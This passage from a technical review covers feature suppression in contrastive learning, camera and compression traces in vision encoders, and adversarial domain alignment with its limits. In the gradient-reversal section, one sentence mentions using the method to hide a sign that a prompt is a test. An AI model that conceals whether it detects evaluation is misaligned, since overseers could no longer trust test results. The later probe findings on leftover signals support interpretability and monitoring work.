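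For example, suppose colour and shape are independent, augmentation changes neither, and the values of each are spread evenly over a sphere. One encoder outputs only the colour, and another outputs only the shape. Both give augmented copies of an input the same representation and spread their representations evenly, so both have the lowest possible loss.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, in which every encoder at the minimum keeps all the content, assumes an encoder with one output number for each content factor. In this example the output has only enough dimensions for either colour or shape, so losing one of them doesn't contradict the theorem.

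Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with various settings on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better for predicting colour but worse for predicting shape and texture, so the loss is a poor guide to which features an encoder has learned. Because the encoders differed in several settings, this correlation does not show that lowering the loss made shape and texture harder to predict.

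Making the matching task harder, by lowering the temperature or using wrong options more similar to the original, led networks to learn more about shape and texture and less about colour. A proof covers the extreme case, where every picture in a comparison has the same colour. Colour then cannot help to find the partner, and any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it.

To avoid this trade-off, they make the task harder in whatever way the current representation finds easy. If s⁺ is the similarity between a copy and its partner, and sᵢ is its similarity to wrong option i, the modified loss is

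−log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ + ε)/τ) ) ]

This is equivalent to moving the partner's representation slightly away from the copy and moving the wrong options towards it. With ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.2, each wrong option becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the right one. The features the network already uses are then no longer quite enough, so it can lower the loss by learning others. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

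With this change, colour, shape and texture each became easier to read at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real pictures were smaller. Accuracy on a hundred ImageNet categories rose from 80.4% to 81.1%, and the share of variance explained when predicting a measure of lung function from medical images rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

### Representation size and imperfect augmentation

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, work out which features contrastive learning suppresses in a linear model. For example, in a picture of a fluffy dog on grass, the class is dog (rather than cat), the subclass is fluffy, and the background is irrelevant. Each feature has a variance, which measures how much it helps to tell pictures apart.

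Suppose the encoder outputs p numbers. The model also has a constant term, which takes part in the competition with a value of 1. Among all the encoders that minimise the loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps only the p largest entries on the list of variances and the constant. Here is an invented example:

| Entry | Value | Kept if p = 3 | Kept if p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
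| Fluffiness | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Grass or forest | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Dog or cat | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.3 | No | No |

With three output numbers, this encoder does not distinguish dogs from cats. Other encoders with the same minimal loss do represent the class, so the loss alone does not cause the suppression. Xue, Joshi and colleagues suspect that gradient descent favours encoders with small weights. They have not proved that it does so here, but in their simulations the trained model dropped the class when an irrelevant feature's variance exceeded the class's.

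The theorem suggests using a larger representation. In a test on CIFAR-100 images with one random bit added, accuracy on the fine categories rose from 11.7% with the narrowest of three ResNet-18s to 34.1% and then 38.5% with the wider ones. The whole network was wider, not just its output, so some of the improvement may have come from its greater capacity.

A larger representation does not always prevent suppression. The team proves that the encoder with the smallest weights ignores the class if the irrelevant features are so varied that nearly every training picture has its own, and if augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. This holds however many numbers the encoder outputs. The result fits their experiments on handwritten digits, where larger representations reduced suppression when there were few random bits, but not when there were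 15.

In such cases, the theorem suggests using augmentations that disrupt the irrelevant features. These augmentations turn those features into style, so the approach works only if no later task needs them.

Labels can also ensure that a network learns the class. Supervised contrastive training matches different pictures from the same class, as well as copies of one picture. But every difference within a class then acts as style. When Xue, Joshi and colleagues trained a network this way on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the 100 fine categories rose for about 200 passes through the data, then fell as the network lost the finer distinctions it had learned.

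Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses reduced both problems. On ordinary CIFAR-100, the combination raised fine-category accuracy from 26.1% with the supervised loss alone to 41.4%. On handwritten digits with added random bits, it raised digit accuracy from 61.2% with the unsupervised loss alone to 79.4%.

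## Invisible traces of cameras and compression in images

Most of the features in the experiments above were visible, such as colour, shape or a pasted digit. A photograph also contains invisible traces of how it was taken and stored. Most cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two, which leaves a faint repeating pattern. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, list this pattern among the traces that cameras leave in an image's fine detail, along with sensor noise, sharpening and compression. JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice, and a quality setting controls how much.

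Many encoders represent the invisible traces that cameras and compression leave in images, even though these traces don't indicate what a picture shows and have no obvious use in recognising objects.

### Which encoders reveal the traces

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 published encoders without training them further. Some were supervised encoders, trained to name ImageNet categories. Others were self-supervised encoders, like DINO, trained on images alone. The rest were vision-language encoders, like CLIP, trained to match images with their captions.

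The team recompressed each picture with one of six JPEG settings (three quality levels, each with full or reduced colour resolution). They then trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the encoder's representation. They ran similar tests for sharpening, resizing, and the formula used to calculate new pixels when resizing. They chose all the settings at random, so the probe could not predict them from a picture's content.

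Vision-language encoders revealed the most about how images had been processed. The best exceeded 80% accuracy on JPEG settings (chance is 16.7%) and on sharpening and resizing (chance is 33.3%). Supervised ConvNeXt encoders, which are modern convolutional networks, also revealed a lot. Self-supervised encoders generally revealed the least.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph, so the team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with recorded camera details. A probe could predict some of these details from a picture's content. For example, if people photograph birds with long lenses, recognising a bird helps to predict the lens. To prevent this, the team ensured that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test data, and masked the central 95% of every picture so that the encoders could not recognise its content.

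When the encoders were given only the remaining border, a probe could identify the camera's manufacturer with over 20% accuracy from every vision-language encoder, and with over 30% from some. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%. The three kinds of encoder differed less than they did for compression, and probes identified some camera settings most accurately from self-supervised encoders.

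### How the traces distort similarity search

Many applications search for similar pictures by comparing representations. To test whether compression interferes with this, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection. They prepared the collection in two ways:

- Pictures of the same category as the test picture had its JPEG setting, and all other pictures had a different one.
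- Pictures of other categories had the test picture's setting, and those of its own category had a different one.

An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate with both collections. Many vision-language encoders were much less accurate with the second, because pictures with matching compression took the place of pictures of the right object. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

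The team also used one setting for the whole collection and another for the test picture, as robustness tests usually do. Accuracy then typically fell only slightly. So an encoder can pass the usual test and still fail when compression happens to correlate with category.

The type of camera had a similar effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each to search for the other. One encoder found the match nearly every time when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the query, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

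### Compression that predicts the category

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose that encoders keep these traces because the traces help with the training task. If pictures of some categories tend to come from particular websites or cameras, their compression helps predict the category.

They measured this association in two versions of ImageNet with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for a perfect association:

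V = √( χ² / (n·m) )

Here χ² measures how far the counts of each combination differ from those expected if the two labels were independent, n is the number of pictures, and m is one less than the number of JPEG settings, because that is the shorter of the two lists of labels. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand categories, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k.

Both values are small and partly due to chance. Even unrelated labels would give an uncorrected value of about 0.03 in a dataset with a thousand categories and 1.28 million images, and about 0.04 in one with 22,000 categories and 14 million images. After allowing for chance, the association is still stronger in the larger dataset.

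Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k contained more information about compression and cameras than encoders of the same design trained on ImageNet-1k, and the traces interfered more with their object recognition. But the datasets also differ in size and categories, so this comparison cannot show that the association caused these differences.

In a controlled test, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet-1k category. They recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data.

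At p = 0, a probe could barely identify the JPEG setting. As p rose, the probe became more accurate and compression interfered more with object recognition. The networks also came to rely on the settings. Once the association was strong, their accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures recompressed by the same rule as the training data. The team found the same pattern in two vision transformers, and also when they tied picture size, rather than compression, to category.

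The network trained on the original pictures revealed more about compression than the one at p = 0. That could reflect the natural association, but random recompression may itself have trained the p = 0 network to ignore compression. Comparing different values of p is cleaner, because all those networks were trained on recompressed pictures.

### Why training keeps a useful trace

At p = 20%, a picture has its category's setting with probability 0.2 + 0.8/22, or about 0.236, and each other setting with probability 0.036. Each setting belongs to about 45 categories, so anyone who can read the setting knows that each of those categories is 6.5 times as likely as any other. This gives about 0.32 bits of information about the category. At p = 100%, the setting gives about 4.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify one category in a thousand.

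A network that is unsure of the category can therefore lower its loss by using the setting. The setting is then no longer a nuisance under Achille and Soatto's definition, because it carries information about the task.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out how much a simple linear classifier should rely on such clues. A *shortcut* is a clue that predicts the label in training but may not do so later. Suppose a shortcut agrees with a two-valued label with probability ρ, and its feature has strength b. If the features that define the label are sometimes misleading, the best weight for the shortcut is

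w = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) / b

The weight is zero only if ρ is one half, when the shortcut is no better than a coin flip. Even when the defining features are perfectly reliable in training, gradient descent gives weight to an equally reliable shortcut because that widens the margin between the classes.

Captions can create the same incentive as category labels. Stojnić and colleagues grouped the captions of about 40 million web pictures into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures with different associations between topic and camera settings, and trained a ResNet-50 on each with CLIP's loss.

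| Association (Cramér's V) | Interference from camera type | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.166 | Usually lowest | Best |
| 0.255 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| 0.396 | Highest | Worst |

The association was less clearly related to how easily a probe could read the traces, so this experiment supports the claim about interference better than the one about readability.

Self-supervised training uses no labels or captions, but two crops of one photograph share traces of the same camera and compression, which can help to match them. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms, these traces are content unless augmentation changes them. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is why self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to the traces but not fully invariant to them.

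The team also trained networks on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all compressed with the same settings. Probes could still identify JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy and resizing with 61.6%, much as in networks trained on real photographs. This result is harder to interpret. The team suggests that the generator reproduces the traces that go with each category. Alternatively, a network might keep some sensitivity to compression if its training pictures never vary in compression, since nothing teaches it to ignore the differences.

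### Where in the network the trace fades or grows

Stojnić and colleagues also probed each of the five blocks of a ResNet-50. Probes could predict JPEG settings well after two blocks and better after the third, whether or not compression was linked to category during training.

After that, the settings became harder to read in the deeper blocks of the network trained on the original pictures, but easier to read all the way to the last block of the network trained with a strong association. The second network's deeper blocks cannot have added information about compression, so they must have made the existing information easier to use.

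Resizing followed the same two patterns, although the team had tied only JPEG settings to category. The network seems to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general.

### Removing the traces

The usual training recipe for these networks already included RandAugment, a standard mix of random alterations. Removing any one alteration usually made the traces easier to read and increased their interference. Adding blur reduced the effects of compression and resizing but had little effect on camera traces. Colour jitter, blur and conversion to greyscale together reduced both kinds of trace. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders in the 2025 study, was trained with these three alterations.

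Ramos and colleagues tested similar alterations on a CLIP-style encoder. The alterations greatly reduced how well a probe could identify compression and other processing, but their effects on camera traces were smaller and less consistent. Yet probes can read relatively little about JPEG settings from the SigLIP family of vision-language encoders, which were trained without heavy augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation.

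Stojnić and colleagues also tried to remove the traces from finished encoders by adding one linear layer and training it against a classifier, a form of adversarial training. The layer starts by passing the representation through unchanged. Ten times over, the method repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the layer and train a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from its output.
2. Freeze the classifier and train the layer to make its predictions uniform, to push apart pictures with the same setting, and to stay close to the original representation.

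This table shows how accurately linear probes could read four traces from a ResNet-50, and how well it recognised objects:

| Treatment | JPEG setting | Resizing | Manufacturer | Aperture | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 11.9% | 78.2% |
| Three added alterations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 11.1% | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 11.4% | 77.2% |
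| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 10.5% | 76.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 5.9% | – |

All four traces stayed readable even with both treatments. Their interference fell further. The next table gives the gap in percentage points between searches in which the trace helps and searches in which it misleads:

| Treatment | JPEG setting | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
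| Three added alterations | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

With both treatments, interference from JPEG settings fell by almost 90%, while the probe kept about 40% of its advantage over guessing. The treatments did more to stop compression from distorting similarity than to make compression harder to detect.

The readability scores come from newly trained linear probes, not from the classifier that the layer was trained to defeat. Stojnić and colleagues report no nonlinear probes, so the scores are a lower limit on what someone could recover.

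Another reason for caution is that the layer multiplies the representation by a square matrix. Unless the matrix collapses some directions completely, undoing the multiplication would make the trace as easy to read as before. Anyone with access to the encoder can also skip the layer and read the original representation.

### Why removing one trace reduced others

Although the added layer was trained only on JPEG labels, it also made resizing and the camera's manufacturer harder to detect from the representations, and it reduced interference from resizing and camera type. It had little effect on aperture. The team saw similar transfer to other traces in a range of published encoders.

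Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the opposite. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, they report that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut often increases its reliance on another. One of their examples comes from ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for a network trained on repainted pictures to reduce its reliance on texture. But this example is mixed, because the watermark lowered accuracy across all categories by less for the network trained on repainted pictures (17.3 points) than for the ordinary one (26.7 points).

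Alavi's linear model shows how removing one shortcut can cause new errors. Li and colleagues built a dataset of city and country cars in which each image has two shortcuts, a background and a second object, that each match the type of car 95% of the time. Suppose the car's own features are reliable 88% of the time. In Alavi's model, a clue with reliability ρ contributes log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), which is about 2.0 for the car's features and 2.9 for each shortcut.

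For a city car on a city street, next to a cow, the total in favour of "city" is 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.0, so the classifier is right. If training removes the influence of the background, the total becomes 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9, and the classifier is wrong, because the cow has the same weight as before and the street no longer cancels it out. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of clues, even when it lowers accuracy on others.

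A street and a cow are separate parts of a picture, and under the model's assumptions, training can remove either without affecting the other. Compression and resizing, by contrast, both change fine pixel detail, so an encoder may detect them with the same features. Removing those features would weaken both signals. This would explain the transfer, and why tying JPEG settings to category made other traces more readable. If this explanation is right, there is little reason to expect the same transfer between unrelated signals, such as compression and a watermark.

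### Better results on drawings, and a possible cost in detecting fakes

Adding colour jitter, blur and greyscale improved the ResNet-50's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. On ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7%. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, it rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. On ImageNet-C, which contains pictures with noise, blur and other damage, it rose only from 44.2% to 45.0%.

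The alterations may have helped for reasons unrelated to camera traces, since training on greyscale pictures is good preparation for sketches. The added layer is a better test because its training varied only compression. It improved the accuracy of many published encoders on these three datasets, especially those that had been most sensitive to the traces, but it sometimes reduced the accuracy of less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

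Sensitivity to fine detail can also help detect generated images. Stojnić and colleagues compared a test picture with labelled real and generated ones and gave it the label of its nearest neighbour. With the ResNet-50 trained on original ImageNet, this method was right 57.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained with a strong association between compression and category did better overall. On pictures from ProGAN, an early generator, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 71.4% at p = 50%. These results suggest that less sensitive encoders are worse at the task, but the team did not test encoders with the traces removed.

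Zhong and colleagues provide indirect support. They trained a network to predict fourteen camera properties and settings, such as manufacturer and aperture, from the fine detail of real photographs. Its features worked well for detecting generated images even when the detector was trained only on photographs, so camera traces can be enough for the task.

They may not be necessary, though. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen encoders and tested them on ten generators. The largest version of DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, reached an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.969 for MetaCLIP 2, a vision-language encoder. Smaller DINOv3 models scored lower, so size matters as well as training method.

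Cozzolino and colleagues passed real photographs through a diffusion model while preserving their content, to find out what the detectors were responding to. The detectors' scores still changed, mainly because of differences in coarse and medium-scale patterns. JPEG compression mostly affects finer detail, and the DINOv3 detector stayed fairly accurate on heavily compressed images. An encoder could therefore lose much of its sensitivity to compression and still detect generated images.

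Other comparisons give conflicting results about which encoders are best. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) found that frozen DINOv3 generalised well to new generators compared with adapted vision-language models. In *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026), vision-language encoders, including SigLIP 2, beat DINOv2 and DINOv3 on another benchmark. The SigLIP family tends to reveal little about JPEG settings, so SigLIP 2's good result does not fit a simple link between detection performance and sensitivity to compression traces.

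Some traces of generation seem to fade in the final layer. Many generators use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. *Déjà VAE* (2026) cites a finding that linear probes on the final layers of recent encoders are "essentially blind" to real photographs that have only passed through such an autoencoder. Its detector therefore uses the intermediate layers of a frozen encoder.

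## Making features the same across domains

Training can remove a compression trace more easily when someone has labelled the traces, but engineers often know only where each input came from. Scans from two hospitals may differ in the scanner, patient preparation, and the patients themselves, and nobody has a complete list of the differences. Domain alignment matches the distribution of features across hospitals, using the hospital's name as a stand-in for all these differences.

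Domains can differ for several reasons. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, point out that medical studies vary because populations differ biologically and because laboratories collect data differently. An encoder that hides which hospital the data came from has to hide both kinds of difference, even though the biological ones may help to predict a disease.

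### Training against a domain classifier

In the standard problem, engineers have labelled inputs from a *source* domain and unlabelled inputs from a *target* domain, and they want a network that works on the target. Ganin and colleagues use three parts: an encoder with weights θf, a label classifier with weights θy, and a domain classifier with weights θd. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of source and target inputs into features.
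2. The label classifier predicts the labels of the source inputs, with an average log loss L_y.
3. The domain classifier predicts whether each input came from the source or the target, with an average log loss L_d.
4. Each classifier changes its weights to reduce its own loss.
5. The encoder changes its weights to reduce L_y and increase L_d.

In symbols, the encoder and the label classifier minimise the following quantity, while the domain classifier maximises it:

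E(θf, θy, θd) = L_y(θf, θy) − λ L_d(θf, θd)

λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to remove domain information relative to predicting labels. The goal of training is a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the domain classifier can lower its own loss by changing its weights slightly.

Ordinary training software only minimises a loss, but here the encoder must increase the domain classifier's loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solves this by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but when the software works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. Suppose the gradient for one feature is −0.4, which means that raising the feature would reduce the domain classifier's loss. With λ = 1, the layer passes +0.4 back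 to the encoder, which then lowers the feature and makes the domain harder to recognise. The same method can hide a writer's gender or a sign that a prompt is a test.

Ganin and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane. The source was two interlocking crescents, one for each label, and the target was the same shape rotated 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified some of the target points, while the adversarially trained one classified all of them correctly.

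*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) trains the encoder to make the domain classifier assign equal probability to every domain, instead of making the classifier's loss as large as possible. The loss is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong, but such a classifier has still detected the domain, and swapping its answers would make it right.

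### The term that training leaves alone

Ganin and colleagues justify their method with a theorem by Shai Ben-David and others. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Apart from a term for the limited amount of data, the theorem says that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + β

Here D is a divergence between the domains, defined as the largest difference between how often two allowed classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often the same two disagree on target inputs. The last term, β, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single allowed classifier can reach.

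The label loss reduces the first term. Fooling the domain classifier reduces the second, since domains that no classifier can tell apart have no divergence. But nothing in the training reduces β, and engineers cannot measure it without target labels. If we apply the theorem to the encoder's features, β also depends on the encoder, so changes that reduce D can increase β.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly this can go with inputs that are single numbers:

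- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0. The label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it.

Before any alignment, a rule that answers 1 when the input lies between −½ and 3/2 classifies every input in both domains correctly, so β is zero. If the encoder then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their features match perfectly, so D is zero.

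However, source features above ½ now have the label 1, while target features above ½ have the label 0. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A classifier with no errors on the source is wrong on every target input, and β has risen from 0 to 1.

A different encoder, one that maps each target input x to 2 − x, would match the features just as well and also align the labels. But both encoders give the same source error and the same feature distributions, so the training loss is no lower for the one that aligns the labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same point about its own example, where the observed data cannot be used to distinguish the worst possible target error from the best.

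The information that the bad encoder discarded was useful. In the raw inputs, a classifier could use the domain to determine which way round to read the labels. In each domain, half of the inputs had the label 1, so the domain alone did not help predict the label, but the domain and the position together did.

### When one domain has more positive cases

A better encoder could have avoided the damage in that example, but no encoder can avoid it if the label is more common in one domain than in the other.

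Suppose 10% of patients are ill at hospital A and 90% at hospital B. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only these features must label the same share of patients, q, as ill at both. Its error rate is at least the gap between q and 10% at A, and at least the gap between q and 90% at B. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 80 percentage points, so a classifier that makes no mistakes at A is wrong about at least 80% of patients at B.

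*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the same 20% accuracy ceiling for another example. In that example, a classifier trained on the source without alignment works on the target, so alignment alone causes the problem.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers features that match imperfectly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap:

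ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [ d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) ]²

The bound holds when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. For the two hospitals, the squared distance between the label distributions is 0.53, so if the features match perfectly, the errors must add up to at least 0.27. This is much weaker than the 0.80 from simple counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their one-dimensional example, where the label is equally common in both domains, the bound is zero although the errors add up to 1.

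They also trained Ganin and colleagues' network on three sets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. In each of four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. We would expect this if better alignment eventually conflicts with the label frequencies, but alignment could also have mixed up the digits, as in the one-dimensional example. These runs do not separate the two causes.

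### The exact price of removing a domain

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, work out how much a representation Z must lose. Let Y be a yes-or-no label and A an attribute with two values, such as the hospital. They assume that the input determines both exactly, so that any loss comes from the representation. Let Δ be the difference between the two hospitals in how common the label is. They prove two results:

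- If Z contains no information about A, then I(Y;Z) is at most H(Y) − Δ·H(A).
- If Z determines Y completely, then I(A;Z) is at least I(A;Y).

The second result is easy to see, because a representation that determines the label also reveals everything that the label reveals about the hospital.

For the first, we can pair patients from the two hospitals and give each pair the same representation, so that nobody can tell which hospital a patient came from. The best pairing matches ill patients with ill ones and healthy with healthy. But if illness is more common at B, some ill patients from B are left over and have to share a representation with healthy patients from A. These leftover patients make up a share Δ of each hospital. Among them, the ill patients are exactly those from B, and the representation hides the hospital, so the remaining uncertainty about who is ill is H(A).

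The table applies both results to two pairs of hospitals of equal size.

| Share of patients who are ill | Information in the label | Lost if the hospital is fully hidden | Hospital information that perfect prediction reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 1.00 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 20% and 30% | 0.81 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.01 bits |

Removing all the domain information that is correlated with the label therefore removes some information about the label too. The second row also shows that this loss can be much larger than the amount of domain information removed. A perfect predictor of the illness would reveal only a hundredth of a bit about the hospital, but removing that information also removes a tenth of a bit about the illness.

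The same happens when the label and the attribute are both continuous. Let ρ be their correlation, and let α be the share of the attribute's variance that the representation can still explain. For α up to ρ², the share of the label's variance that the representation can explain is at most

( √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + |ρ|√α )²

Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that this limit is reachable when the underlying features follow a Gaussian distribution. If the attribute and the label have a correlation of 0.5, a representation with the attribute fully removed can explain at most 75% of the label's variance. Keeping 5% of the attribute's variance raises that maximum to 91%, so most of the loss comes from removing the last 5%.

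Networks in practice can be far from these limits. The team trained several on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 while hiding the person's gender. Adversarial training reduced the information about gender from 0.092 to 0.068 bits and the information about income from 0.216 to 0.202 bits. In theory, a representation with no information about gender could have kept 0.628 bits about income. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, since the theory assumes that census answers determine a person's income exactly, and they do not. Even so, the network lost some accuracy before reaching the point where hiding gender must reduce it.

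### Leaving in what the label reveals

If perfect predictions must reveal some domain information, training could aim to keep exactly that amount. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) built a method around this idea in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*. Their problem is harder than the one above because the network learns from several labelled domains and must then work on a new one.

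Full invariance and the best possible accuracy provably conflict whenever I(A;Y), the mutual information between the domain A and the label Y, is greater than H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the input X. Label noise can raise H(Y|X) enough that this condition no longer holds. With clean labels H(Y|X) is zero, so the two goals conflict whenever the label depends on the domain.

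One dataset in the experiments, WISDM, contains movement recordings from 36 people who walked, jogged, climbed stairs and so on. Some unathletic people avoided the strenuous activities, so knowing who made a recording helps to predict the activity. Ordinary adversarial training aims to remove all information about the person. The new method instead trains the encoder to make the domain classifier's output match how often each person appears among recordings with the same label. If 5% of the jogging recordings come from one person, the target probability for that person is 5% on every jogging recording.

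As a control, the team trained the same network to match each domain's overall frequency, which again means hiding the domain completely. The table gives average accuracy on new domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ganin and colleagues' method | Control | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, uneven frequencies | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS, pictures in four styles | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
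| WISDM, movement | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP, emotion in speech | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

The new method beat its control on all four, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The gains are small, but the two methods differ only in how much domain information they are designed to leave in.

The poor result for Ganin and colleagues' method on IEMOCAP comes from a single speaker, for whom accuracy fell from 76.6% to 47.2%. Averaged across the other nine speakers, adversarial training did slightly better than ordinary training.

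These theorems concern accuracy on the domains used in training, and a clue that improves accuracy there may reduce it on other domains. Akuzawa and colleagues found that for some target domains, full hiding did better than their method at a well-chosen strength. They suggest that losing accuracy on the source domains was sometimes worth it. But engineers have to choose the strength without any data from the target domain, and accuracy dropped quickly when the strength was wrong.

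### What probes find after alignment

Deng and colleagues prove that a flexible enough adversary is least successful only when all the domains have identical feature distributions. If training reached that point, no probe could predict the domain better than chance. Researchers have to train a fresh probe to find out how close real training comes.

Tzeng and colleagues trained an image network to produce similar features for pictures of office objects from Amazon and from a webcam. They based their test on a game called "name the dataset", in which a classifier guesses which collection a photograph came from. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell the two sources apart using features from the network's second-to-last layer. Its accuracy was 99% with the original network's features, but only 56% with features trained to confuse a domain classifier.

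Ganin and colleagues estimate the divergence between domains as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the probe's error rate, so a probe that makes no mistakes gives a divergence of 2. Their estimate fell from 1.96 to 0.24.

That is a large drop, but the probe learned from only 160 pictures. With so few examples, a classifier can easily miss a signal spread thinly over many features. The original network had also not been fine-tuned on office objects, so some of the drop may come from the extra training rather than the confusion loss. On object categories with no labelled target pictures, the confusion loss raised accuracy only modestly, from 62.0% to 64.8%.

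In *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning*, Bethge, Hallgarten and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise participants' emotions from four combined collections of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The collections differed in equipment, participants and the films or music videos shown. Without adversarial training, a classifier probing the network's features identified which collection a recording came from with more than 50% accuracy.

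With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. The team also fitted a separate naive Bayes classifier to the features after every pass through the data. It recovered less information about the collection as the adversarial pressure grew. The team reported a 35% drop in leakage, so some of the signal was probably still there even when the adversary's accuracy was at chance. Naive Bayes also looks at each feature separately, so it would miss a signal that appears only in combinations of features, like the sign stored in two numbers in the earlier example.

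Bethge and colleagues balanced the data so that every emotion was equally common in every collection. In theory, then, hiding which collection a recording came from need not lower accuracy. In their main test, accuracy was 40.5% with adversarial training and 40.4% without it. But guessing among three emotions would give about 33%, so the network had little accuracy to lose. When the team used hand-computed features instead of the raw recordings, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 38.7%.

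The clearest evidence that alignment leaves a signal behind comes from Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity. They also trained an adversary to predict the mouse's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source study from the network's features. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder.

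The training worked as measured by the adversary's performance. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the truth. But a linear probe (logistic regression) trained on the finished features still recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes. Stronger adversarial pressure usually made the probe less accurate, but the signal never disappeared.

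Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too weak, or that some attributes may be correlated with age, so that the network could not remove them and still predict age well. The second explanation is plausible because different studies often use mice of different ages. But the adversary had several layers and the probe had only one, so the adversary could in principle have used anything the probe found. More likely, the encoder had learned to defeat that particular adversary. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same kind of leak in text.

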